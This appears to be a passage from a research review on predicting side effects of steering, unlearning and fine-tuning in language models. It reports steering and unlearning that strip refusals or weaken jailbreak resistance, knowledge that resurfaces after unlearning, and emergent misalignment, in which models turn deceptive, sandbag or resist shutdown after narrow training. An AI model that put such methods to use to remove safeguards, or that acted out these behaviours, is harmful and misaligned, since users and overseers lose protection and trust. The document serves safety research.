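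Earlier work, including Pinto's own, described transfer with a ratio of effects at one strength α:

*T*(α) = effect in the agent at α / effect in chat at α

*T* depends on the chosen strength, so a *T* of 2 doesn't mean that the agent is twice as sensitive in general. Suppose both curves level off at about the same height, but the agent's rises earlier. At a strength where only the agent's curve has risen, *T* could be 10. Once both curves have leveled off, *T* is close to 1, and it drops below 1 if the agent's final level is slightly lower.

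The table shows the six cases that passed Pinto's validity checks. Units of strength differ between models, so only the percentages are comparable.

| Model and direction | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Agent as % of chat | Range of *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, raise refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121% | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, raise refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| OLMo-2-7B, lower refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% | 0.59 to 3.88 |
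| Qwen2.5-7B, raise refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B, raise refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | Not calculated |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lower refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% | 0.87 to 2.61 |

In all five cases with a value for *T*, the range includes 1, so the same vector looks stronger in the agent at some steering strengths and weaker at others. *T* can also be nearly equal for two models whose midpoints shift in opposite directions. It was 1.00 on Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 on Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 53, but Llama's midpoint rose in the agent and Qwen's fell.

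The midpoint fell in three models, barely moved in Qwen2.5-3B and rose only in Llama, where the result is less certain. Even without Llama, the downward shifts are large enough to matter. Lowering refusal in Qwen2.5-7B took about a third as much steering strength in the agent as in chat, so a developer who kept the chat setting would steer the agent much harder than intended.

Steering that hard can also produce a false shift by making the output incoherent. In OLMo-2-7B, the fitted midpoint for raising refusal went from 17 in chat to 37 in the agent, apparently the largest increase in the study. But only 23% of the agent's answers were coherent at a strength of 30, and 1% at 43. When Pinto instead used the point where the observed response crossed the halfway level, the midpoint appeared to fall by 3.6. Pinto excluded this case.

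Pinto also tried to predict the shift from internal measurements. The chosen measure had put four models, and then five, in the right order. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto recorded a prediction that its midpoint would rise in the agent, by more than Llama's after normalization, but the midpoint fell by 38%. Perfect orderings of so few models are weak evidence, since a useless measure would order four models correctly one time in 24. Billa's *A*_lin did no better at this task. Its average error across four models was 69 units of strength, compared with 9 for always guessing the average shift. *A*_lin is meant to predict steering success within one setting, and this result does not count against that use.

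Simple physical explanations also failed to predict how the midpoint moved. Activations were 9–14% smaller in the agent than in chat, so a fixed push was relatively larger and the midpoint should have fallen in every model. Two other measures, how far the unsteered activations already pointed along the vector and how much movement each unit of strength produced, also predicted a fall for Llama, but its midpoint rose.

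The chat prompt included an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the agent format. It also covers only refusal. Even so, it shows that a developer cannot predict from other models whether a steering strength chosen for chat should be raised or lowered for an agent.

### Between models with different flawed training

A developer might also build a fix on one misbehaving model and apply it to another. Earlier research on emergent misalignment suggested this might work, because models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice seemed to share a "misalignment direction" in their activations, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If so, a single steering vector might correct all of them.

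Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on Olmo-3.1-32B while studying how misbehavior depends on a prompt's distance from the training data. They fine-tuned one copy on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and extracted a misalignment direction from each. They then removed one direction at a time from the medical model's activations. For a direction *d* of length 1, removal means subtracting the part of each activation *h* that lies along it:

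*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

With no direction removed, 4.48% of the medical model's answers were both coherent and misaligned. Removing the model's own direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.28%, more than three times the original.

The two directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04 across layers. By contrast, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. The form of the training data seems to matter as much as its content. In Qwen2.5-32B, the medical direction had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction from a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences written as chat. Rewriting those preferences as code lowered the similarity to −0.12.

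A similarity near zero is a good reason to expect no benefit, since removing one direction barely changes another at right angles to it. But it gives no reason to expect the misalignment rate to triple. Perhaps the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that limits misalignment in the medical model, but the experiment does not test that. The result also comes from one pair of datasets in one model, scored on eight questions. It refutes the idea that a single direction always works, but does not show how often a vector derived from one dataset increases misalignment in a model trained on another.

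### Side effects on behaviors nobody targeted

Even when a steering vector is used in its original model and setting, it can change behaviors other than the one it targets. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *SteeringSafety* with 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behavior and moral judgment. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. Reducing hallucination and reducing bias are safety interventions, while removing refusal tests how easily someone could break a model's safeguards.

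If *y* is a model's score on a dataset before steering and *y*′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1, the benchmark's two measures are

effectiveness = average of (*y*′ − *y*) / (1 − *y*), over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (*y*′ − *y*)²), over all the other datasets

An effectiveness of 0.5 means steering closed half the gap to a perfect score. Entanglement measures how much steering changed everything else. It squares each change, so an accidental improvement raises it as much as an accidental harm of the same size.

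Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods. DIM sets the activations' component along a difference-of-means direction to zero, while ACE sets it to a typical value. CAA, PCA and LAT add a vector to the activations and differ mainly in how they find it. DIM and ACE were the most effective at removing refusal and reducing bias. For refusal, both closed more than half the gap on Llama and Qwen. Results on hallucination were weaker and less consistent.

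Steering had large side effects, even though the researchers had discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. Social behaviors such as flattery and favoring particular brands worsened by up to 76%. Removing refusal often damaged moral judgment, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. The models largely kept their reasoning ability, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes.

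Steering's side effects depend on the method as well as the target behavior. On Llama, Siu and colleagues used both PCA and CAA to reduce unsupported claims. PCA also reduced answers that contradicted the supplied text, but CAA made them more common. A developer who switched methods after testing for side effects would have to test again.

A smaller model is only a partial guide to a larger one. Siu and colleagues divided effectiveness by entanglement for three sizes of Qwen-2.5, so that a higher ratio means more benefit for each unit of side effects and a negative one means that the target behavior got worse. For bias, the results were:

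| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 3.51 | 3.34 | 8.70 |
| DIM | −2.67 | 0.53 | 6.76 |
| PCA | 2.39 | 0.80 | 5.18 |
| ACE | −0.23 | 0.17 | 2.09 |
| CAA | −0.23 | 1.41 | −0.05 |

LAT was the best method at every model size, so a developer who picked the best method on the smallest model would also have picked the best one for the larger models. But DIM went from worst on the smallest model to second best on the largest.

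Steering only when the prompt resembles the target behavior can limit side effects. For refusal, this kept the full effect and removed much of the entanglement. It worked poorly for bias, probably because questions that reveal bias look like ordinary prompts, so steering was triggered too often. Flattery also occurs in ordinary conversation, so a fix for it could have the same problem.

The benchmark has its own limitations. Answers were at most 64 tokens long, none of the tests involved agents, and Siu and colleagues did not score whether steered text stayed coherent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* points out this last limitation.

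### Side effects that appear only under changed prompts

Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Most included tests of fluency or general ability, only two tested closely related behaviors, and none tested whether those behaviors persisted when the prompts changed.

Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak result on Llama-3.1-8B came from a larger experiment that used five steering methods on four models to reduce refusal of harmless requests. This steering is meant to make models more useful, but as with any other intervention, the question is whether it damages safety. Either the training examples or the method itself included a safeguard to preserve refusal of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé created the changed prompts by combining 25 jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests. The table shows each model's safety score before steering and the range of changes across the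 five methods.

| Model | Harmful requests: before | Change | With jailbreak text: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | +0.04 for all five | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

In these results, testing on plain harmful requests gave little warning of safety losses under jailbreaks. Safety on plain requests fell significantly in only 4 of the 20 combinations of model and method. In all of the other 16, safety under jailbreaks still fell, counting drops of any size. The 20 combinations share data and attacks, so they are not independent trials.

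In Qwen-2.5-7B, adding jailbreak text to a harmful request moved the model's activations toward those for harmless requests. The steering vectors increase compliance with requests that produce activations like these, which may be why they also increase compliance with jailbreaks. Methods that reduced needless refusals more also tended to weaken jailbreak resistance more.

Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory. The steered models followed the document more often and still answered correctly from memory when there was no document. But steering also made distracting text more likely to change their answers.

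### What a developer could have foreseen

A developer who looked at each question separately, and not just at the average, would have seen from the start that Tan and colleagues' weaker vectors pushed many answers within a dataset the wrong way. Development results also gave a fair idea of which vectors would still work after a modest change of prompt.

A developer who compared the two directions would not have expected the repair in Olmo to help, and the comparison takes little computation once both directions exist. But only a test would have shown that the repair increased misalignment.

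The same kind of comparison can help predict damage to refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors for unrelated traits made jailbreaks more or less successful, and that in all but the smallest of six models, the effect closely followed the vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction. A vector that points against refusal is therefore a bad sign, but a vector that doesn't overlap with refusal can still do damage. One of Goyal and Daumé's methods makes the steering vector perpendicular to a refusal direction, and it still lowered the jailbreak safety score in all four models, by 9 to 25 points.

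A developer could not have predicted from the chat results which way the midpoint would move in an agent, and Pinto's attempt to predict it failed on the first new model. The political shifts in *SteeringSafety* were no easier to predict, since the same target produced opposite changes in different models. The developer with the flattery fix therefore can't infer from good chat results what strength to use in the agent or how the fix will affect concealed mistakes. Pinto advises measuring the whole dose-response curve in the setting where the model will run. For concealment, that would mean running the agent at several steering strengths on tasks where it makes mistakes, which is already a small version of the direct evaluation.

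## Predicting what unlearning will remove

A developer who plans to make a model unlearn something needs to predict whether the target knowledge will resurface (under-forgetting) and what else the model will lose (over-forgetting). Researchers have proposed two scores that estimate how hard an item will be to unlearn, but both mostly address under-forgetting, and only for the item's exact wording.

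Many of the experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget a few. This gives them exact control over what the model learned. It also makes the task unrealistic, as Peleg and colleagues point out, because a deployed model's knowledge of a real person or event is connected to much else that it knows.

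### Disturbing the weights

*A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its score on an analogy with brain injury. Long-term memories usually survive a mild injury, while recent ones often don't. Similarly, a text should be hard to unlearn if small random changes to a model's weights barely affect how likely the model is to produce it.

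Their score is called memory removal difficulty, or MRD. Let *P*ₜ(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that a model with weights θ gives to token *t* of the text. The researchers add random noise δ to the weights, calculate the relative change for each token, add up the changes and average over many draws of noise:

MRD = | average over δ of Σ (*P*ₜ(θ) − *P*ₜ(θ + δ)) / *P*ₜ(θ) |

Despite the name, a low MRD means that the text is hard to unlearn.

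To check the score, Feng and colleagues took ten random items from TOFU and ten from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, using a different 7-billion-parameter model for each benchmark. They counted how many training updates several unlearning methods needed to remove each item. Items with a lower MRD generally needed more updates, and the order was largely the same across methods. But ten items per benchmark is a very small sample, and the researchers reported no error rate. They also stopped training once the model could no longer reproduce the item's text well, so the number of updates doesn't measure how hard it is to stop the model from answering rephrased questions.

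Feng and colleagues conclude that texts the model already considers likely are harder to unlearn, but their own averages point the other way. High-probability items have an MRD of 0.77 and low-probability items 0.35, which would make the high-probability items easier. The likely cause is that the formula divides by *P*ₜ, a logarithm that is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of a token, so the result is large. *OFMU* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods collapse on items that the model was confident about beforehand, so MRD may rate some of the hardest items as easy. The formula also adds up the tokens without dividing by their number, so a text may look easier just because it is long.

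### Comparing circuits

The other score, circuit-guided unlearning difficulty (CUD), comes from *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). A circuit is the set of connections inside a model that contribute most to a particular output. CUD is based on the idea that items with similar circuits should be about equally hard to unlearn.

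The researchers first need examples of easy and hard items. They run unlearning while searching for the items that the model loses most readily and those it still reproduces well afterwards. They repeat this five times and keep the items that turn up every time. From the original model, they then extract one reference circuit for the easy group and one for the hard group. If *s*_E and *s*_H are the similarities between a new item's circuit and these two references, then

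CUD = (1 − *s*_E) / ((1 − *s*_E) + (1 − *s*_H))

The score is 0 for an item whose circuit matches the easy reference and 1 for one that matches the hard reference.

Cheng and colleagues used CUD to select easy and hard sets of TOFU items, then unlearned each set in Llama-3.2-1B with four methods. GradDiff raises the model's error on the items to forget while training it to keep the rest. NPO lowers the probability of the original answers relative to the starting model, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO. UNDIAL trains the model on adjusted versions of its own outputs. The table shows how much the model's answers differ from the correct ones. Higher scores mean more forgetting, and the model scored 22 before unlearning.

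| Method | Hard set | Default set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 33.2 | 43.4 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 35.7 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 47.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 57.9 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Average | 43.7 | 57.8 | 61.1 |

The hard set scored 14.1 points below the default on average, and the easy set only 3.3 points above it, so CUD is better at finding unusually hard items than unusually easy ones. The unlearning method matters just as much, since UNDIAL removed more of the hard set than GradDiff removed of the easy set. These results are group averages, so they don't show how often an individual item with a low score remains after unlearning.

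The evidence that CUD carries over to new methods is fairly good. The references came from a GradDiff-style objective, but the hard set was also harder for the other three methods. In separate experiments on movie recommendations with GPT-2 and Llama 3, the hard sets scored about 20 points below the default. But Cheng and colleagues did not try references from one topic on another, and a circuit from one model has no direct counterpart in a model with different layers. A developer with a new topic would have to find new references by running trial unlearning, which took about an hour for a tenth of TOFU. CUD therefore predicts the result for one item from results already obtained for similar items.

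MRD and CUD are also negatively correlated across TOFU (−0.27, with both scaled so that higher means harder), so at least one of them is a poor measure of difficulty in general.

Earlier work on image classifiers gives some reason to be cautious about any such score. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found several measures that tracked difficulty, such as how much the model's overall performance suffered, but these were available only after unlearning. An item's distance from the boundary between two classes, which a developer could calculate in advance, had no clear relationship with difficulty. The same item's difficulty may also depend on how success is tested. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) derives a lower bound under which unlearning gets harder as the test gets stricter.

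### Questions the training did not include

Peleg and colleagues measured how much a stricter test of forgetting can change the result. They took 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster and wrote three kinds of question about each. A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the event. An indirect question never names the event, so the model has to identify it from other information, such as a date. Each question has 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the wordings reveals it.

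The table gives the percentage of facts that Llama-3.2-3B still revealed after unlearning. The RMU method scrambles the model's activations on the target material, while JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any form | Any form, after richer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
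| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In all but the last column, the forget examples were direct questions only. A developer who tested RMU only on direct questions would have concluded that 96% of the facts were gone, even though other questions could still bring out every one of them. The richer training added reverse questions and more examples of what to keep, which fixed most of NPO's failures but barely helped RMU.

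In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) found a similar pattern with facts from Wikidata. They trained Llama-3-8B on direct questions and held out every other kind. After NPO, the model failed 64% of direct questions and 60% of paraphrases, but only 41% of multi-step questions and 21% of reverse ones. After an editing method called WISE, it failed fewer direct questions than after NPO (32%) but more reverse ones (45%). Success on direct questions is therefore a much better guide to success on paraphrases than on reverse questions, where it is a poor guide even for choosing between methods.

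Unlearning settings chosen for one topic may work on others. Peleg and colleagues tuned each method on the *Challenger* facts, then used it to unlearn four topics in sequence, including the Salem witch trials and Steve Jobs's medical history. With JensUn++, Llama-3.2-3B revealed no facts from the first three topics and three of the 25 facts (12%) from the last. With four other methods, the average share of facts it revealed across the topics ranged from 14% to 38%.

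### Other languages

Transfer between languages is the only kind for which researchers have found a simple advance predictor. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into four more languages. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, made it unlearn two authors in the same or another language, and then questioned it. The table shows how much unlearning changed the model's score for correct answers when they questioned it in the language in which it had learned the facts.

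| Learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning nearly always worked when it was done in the language the facts were learned in, and mostly failed when it was done in another. The largest exceptions involved English and languages that share its script, but the effect was stronger in one direction. Unlearning in English removed 55 points of knowledge learned in Turkish, while unlearning in Turkish removed only 16 points of knowledge learned in English. Even when unlearning transferred best between languages, the score fell only to 44.

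*Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal et al., 2026) tested ten languages on the model Aya-Expanse 8B and also found that forgetting stayed mostly in the language used for unlearning. Similarity in sentence structure best predicted how far it spread to other languages. The pattern was similar across three unlearning methods (correlations between methods were 0.77 to 0.92), so a developer could measure it with one method and expect a similar pattern from another.

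Peleg and colleagues found much less leakage between languages. Adding French and Spanish questions, role-play and other jailbreaks raised the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points. The difference may be because they unlearned in English, probably the language in which the model knew the facts best, whereas the worst failures in Xiang and colleagues' experiment occurred when the model had learned the facts in one language and unlearned them in another.

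### What else the model loses

Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 44% of Peleg and colleagues' questions about the shuttle *Challenger* that had nothing to do with the disaster. After unlearning from the simpler training data, this fell to between 0% and 16%, depending on the method, but general-knowledge accuracy stayed within two points of the original 86% for every method except GradDiff. RMU even disrupted unrelated questions that contained the word "Challenger", but not those with "challenger" in lower case. Including examples of nearby facts that the model should keep in the training data reduced the damage. After unlearning all four topics, the model trained with JensUn++ still correctly answered 39% of the questions closest to the forgotten material, compared with 17–31% for the other methods.

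The damage is easy to miss because researchers usually average over everything the model should keep. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, divide this material into an adjacent part, closely related to the target, and a remote part. They also show that repairing the adjacent part can undo some of the unlearning. When they trained a model to recover the adjacent part while holding the average error on the forgotten items constant, it began to get many of the forgotten items right again. Its error fell on the forgotten items that most resembled the adjacent ones and rose on the rest, so the average didn't change.

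Unlearning can also change behavior far from the target. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove refusals instead of knowledge. They wanted to let a developer relax a model's refusals in one area, such as for a medical chatbot, without affecting others. The table shows the percentage of prompts that two models refused before and after they removed refusals in the category they call safety. The last row is accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

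| Area | Mistral-7B before | After | Qwen-2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 |

Refusals of cybersecurity prompts fell by almost as many points as refusals in the target area, and by more in relative terms, while general knowledge hardly changed. Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but the term usually covers broader misbehavior, and they measured only lost refusals. When they removed cybersecurity refusals instead, safety refusals fell by 30 points in Mistral but only 7 in Qwen.

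MRD and CUD can't predict this because they score the items to be forgotten, not the model's other behaviors. Mushtaq and colleagues found a possible warning sign in Mistral's activations before unlearning. The direction for cybersecurity overlapped most with safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with all the other areas. The side effects spread in roughly the same pattern, but toxicity refusals barely fell in Mistral despite the overlap. The evidence covers only two interventions and there is no cut-off, so the measure can suggest which areas to test but can't rule any out.

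Adding examples of refusals from the affected areas to the training undid part of the damage. In Mistral, this fully restored cybersecurity refusals but brought bias refusals back only to 56.5%. The repair also requires knowing which areas will be affected, and the developer lacks that prediction.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

After unlearning, a model can fail every test question and still contain the knowledge needed to answer. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changed the later layers, which turn the model's internal representation into words, and left the earlier ones largely intact. They recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma by steering the unlearned models, with no further training. Later fine-tuning can also bring knowledge back, even when the new data is unrelated to it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan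 and colleagues, 2025) reports that quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, can do the same. Developers often fine-tune and quantize a model after their safety tests, so a prediction about the original model may not hold for the released version.

More forceful unlearning can damage a model's other abilities. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that current methods tend either to leave knowledge recoverable or to ruin general performance. Feng and colleagues' results on WMDP illustrate both outcomes. Plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target text less likely, cut accuracy on biology questions to 25%, the level of guessing on four-option questions, but it also cut MMLU accuracy to 25%. NPO kept MMLU accuracy at 58% but left biology accuracy at 63%. This rose slightly, to 64%, when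 MRD was used to decide which items to unlearn first.

A difficulty score could have ranked those items perfectly without showing that the model would still answer most of the biology questions. The ranking shows which items are most likely to survive unlearning, but not how many will, and for a hazardous ability a few survivors may be enough. Suppose an ability rests on 25 facts and each has a 3% chance of surviving. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one fact survives is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. Real facts are related, so the true figure could be quite different, but neither MRD nor CUD provides the survival probability that this calculation requires. An ability also includes reasoning, and a model that has lost a fact may work it out from others that it kept.

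## Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning before training

A developer could also try to stop flattery by fine-tuning the assistant on a thousand conversations that contain honest feedback. Before training, the developer would want to know what else the model will learn from them. Some forecasting methods run the original model on the data and measure its activations, while others use a language model to read the data. Nearly all of them predict whether a dataset will make a model worse, and there is much less evidence on whether a remedy will spread to a new behavior.

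### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security holes, and the models became harmful or deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, reckless sports tips and unpopular aesthetic preferences. A developer who read the training examples would have expected the models to write insecure code or give bad medical advice, but not to become harmful or deceptive on unrelated topics.

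Some datasets affect a model in ways that a person could not predict by reading them. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from text that never mentions it, such as number sequences written by another model that has the preference.

### Adding the data's average to the activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, looked for such hidden signals in the model's activations. They call the task Data2Behavior and their method Manipulating Data Features, or MDF. They run the original model on each of the *n* training examples, record the activation *h*ᵢ at the last token in every layer, and take the average:

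*h*_data = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ

They then ask the original model a set of test questions while adding a multiple of this average to its activations *a*:

*a*′ = *a* + α *h*_data

MDF's forecast is the share of answers that show the behavior. The method amounts to steering, except that it does not subtract the average of a second, contrasting set of examples. As a result, *h*_data also includes the language, format and topic of the training data. The method works only if the unwanted trait is strong enough to show up despite these other features.

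MDF was tested on datasets that instill a preference for a target animal, place or leader without naming it. A keyword search and a GPT-4o review both found no sign of the target in the datasets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favorite animal, place or leader.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MDF forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
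| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

MDF forecast the direction of the change correctly for three of the four targets and its size roughly correctly for two. It forecast a mild bias toward Reagan, but the model ended up naming Reagan almost every time. It also forecast a rise in the preference for New York City, but that preference nearly disappeared.

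The safety results have a similar problem. The next table gives the share of attack prompts that drew an unsafe answer from the same model. Before fine-tuning, that share was 40.8%.

| Training data | After fine-tuning | MDF forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 41.9% | 47.3% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 44.9% | 52.1% |
| Secure code | 47.9% | 45.1% |
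| Insecure code | 45.4% | 44.9% |

All four datasets made the model less safe, as MDF predicted. MDF rated the two instruction datasets as the most dangerous, but the two code datasets turned out to be worse. The rank correlation between prediction and result is −0.6, although four datasets are too few to establish much.

The forecast also depends heavily on the strength α. For the instructions without safety topics, it is 46.9% at a strength of 1, 52.1% at 2 and 1.1% at 3, where the output has collapsed. The researchers tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. For both instruction datasets they reported the forecast at 2, although the forecast at 1 was closer to the actual result, so "best" seems to mean highest. A method that always takes the highest value will rarely predict a fall, which may partly explain the error on New York City. A developer would need a rule for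 choosing the strength before knowing the actual result.

On Qwen3-14B, MDF took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning. However, every example in the preference datasets came from a biased source. Mixtures of biased and ordinary data, which are more realistic, were left to future work.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues made a narrower prediction. They assumed that a dataset causes emergent misalignment and tried to predict which prompts will draw misaligned answers. Their predictor is the distance between a prompt's activation *h*(*p*) and the average activation *h̄* of the training prompts, both measured in the original model:

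distance(*p*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*p*), *h̄*)

The experiment covered 12 combinations of six models and four flawed datasets. After fine-tuning, each model answered 822 prompts from real chatbot users, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for evilness. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so those prompts don't draw evil answers from just any model.

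The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the outcome for a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the layer with the strongest correlation, which a developer could not identify before training. The choice of layer matters less because the pattern appears across many layers.

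Distance fails to predict evilness when a question's wording changes but its meaning does not. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight standard questions or added random tokens to the end. The random tokens alone changed a model's evilness score on the same question by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. The correlation between distance and evilness ranged from −0.23 to +0.07 across three models and both kinds of rewording. A developer could therefore use distance to find risky topics, but not to conclude that a particular prompt is safe.

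Li and colleagues found a better predictor for rewordings, but a developer can use it only after fine-tuning the model and grading hundreds of its answers. They fitted a direction in the original model's activations to the fine-tuned model's evilness scores on the 822 prompts. Positions along this direction correlated with evilness at +0.33 to +0.75 across the rewordings.

Li and colleagues use the distance pattern to argue that emergent misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts. A popular alternative explanation is that narrow training gives the model a generally evil persona, which should make harm appear almost everywhere. As evidence for their view, Li and colleagues told four of the original models to be evil and found an average correlation of only −0.08 between distance and evilness, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But individual results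 for the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the instruction produced almost the same pattern as fine-tuning, so the evidence against a persona is weaker than it looks from the averages.

The format of the data matters too. Writing the same content as code instead of advice cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. A forecast based only on the content of the examples would miss this effect.

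### Projection onto persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Projection measures how far an activation *h* lies along the vector *v*:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

A dataset whose activations lie further along the sycophancy vector should push the model further toward sycophancy. Unlike MDF, this method checks for one named trait at a time, so the developer must already suspect the trait. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 work as evidence that shifts toward a persona vector can predict changes in behavior.

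Li and colleagues got less encouraging results from a related test, in which they projected the activations for their reworded questions onto a general misalignment direction extracted from the fine-tuned model. The correlation with evilness was +0.69 in one case but between −0.06 and +0.34 in the other five. Their attempt to reuse one model's direction on another had also shown that a direction that describes one kind of flawed training may not describe another.

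### Reading the training data

Only the company that built a closed model can measure its internals, so outsiders can't use activation-based methods on it. Forecasters that read the fine-tuning data instead don't need this access. Chen and colleagues tested several of them with AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions. Each question is whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will increase one of 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy, resisting shutdown or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

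Ten of the datasets each target one failure mode in one subject, such as business advice that praises the user's bad ideas. GPT-4o wrote the examples, and the researchers kept only those that showed the failure but were not flagged by a GPT-5 safety monitor. Six more datasets contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 datasets come from two real training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and most of these 16 have faulty examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

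To measure a failure mode, the researchers use 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each. The model answers every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. The failure counts as having emerged only if the increase passes both parts of a rule:

- A one-sided paired Wilcoxon test, which compares the two rates question by question, gives *p* < 0.05.
- The average increase is larger than τ = μ + *K*σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after six harmless fine-tuning runs on the same model.

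The researchers choose *K* for each model so that at most 5% of harmless runs would exceed the threshold. The second part is necessary because almost any fine-tuning shifts the answers a little. Some increases that pass both parts are still small. In 15% of the positive cases from datasets other than the harmless ones, the average increase is less than one percentage point. Excluding these cases does not weaken the results.

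The test set pairs five stronger models with nine datasets, all of them absent from training. The failure emerged in 95 of its 426 cases (about 22%). The 426 cases come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, each scored on 15 or 16 failure modes, so they provide much less independent evidence than 426 separate experiments would.

Chen and colleagues' best forecaster combines four signals:

- The base rate *r* is how often this failure emerged across earlier fine-tuning runs.
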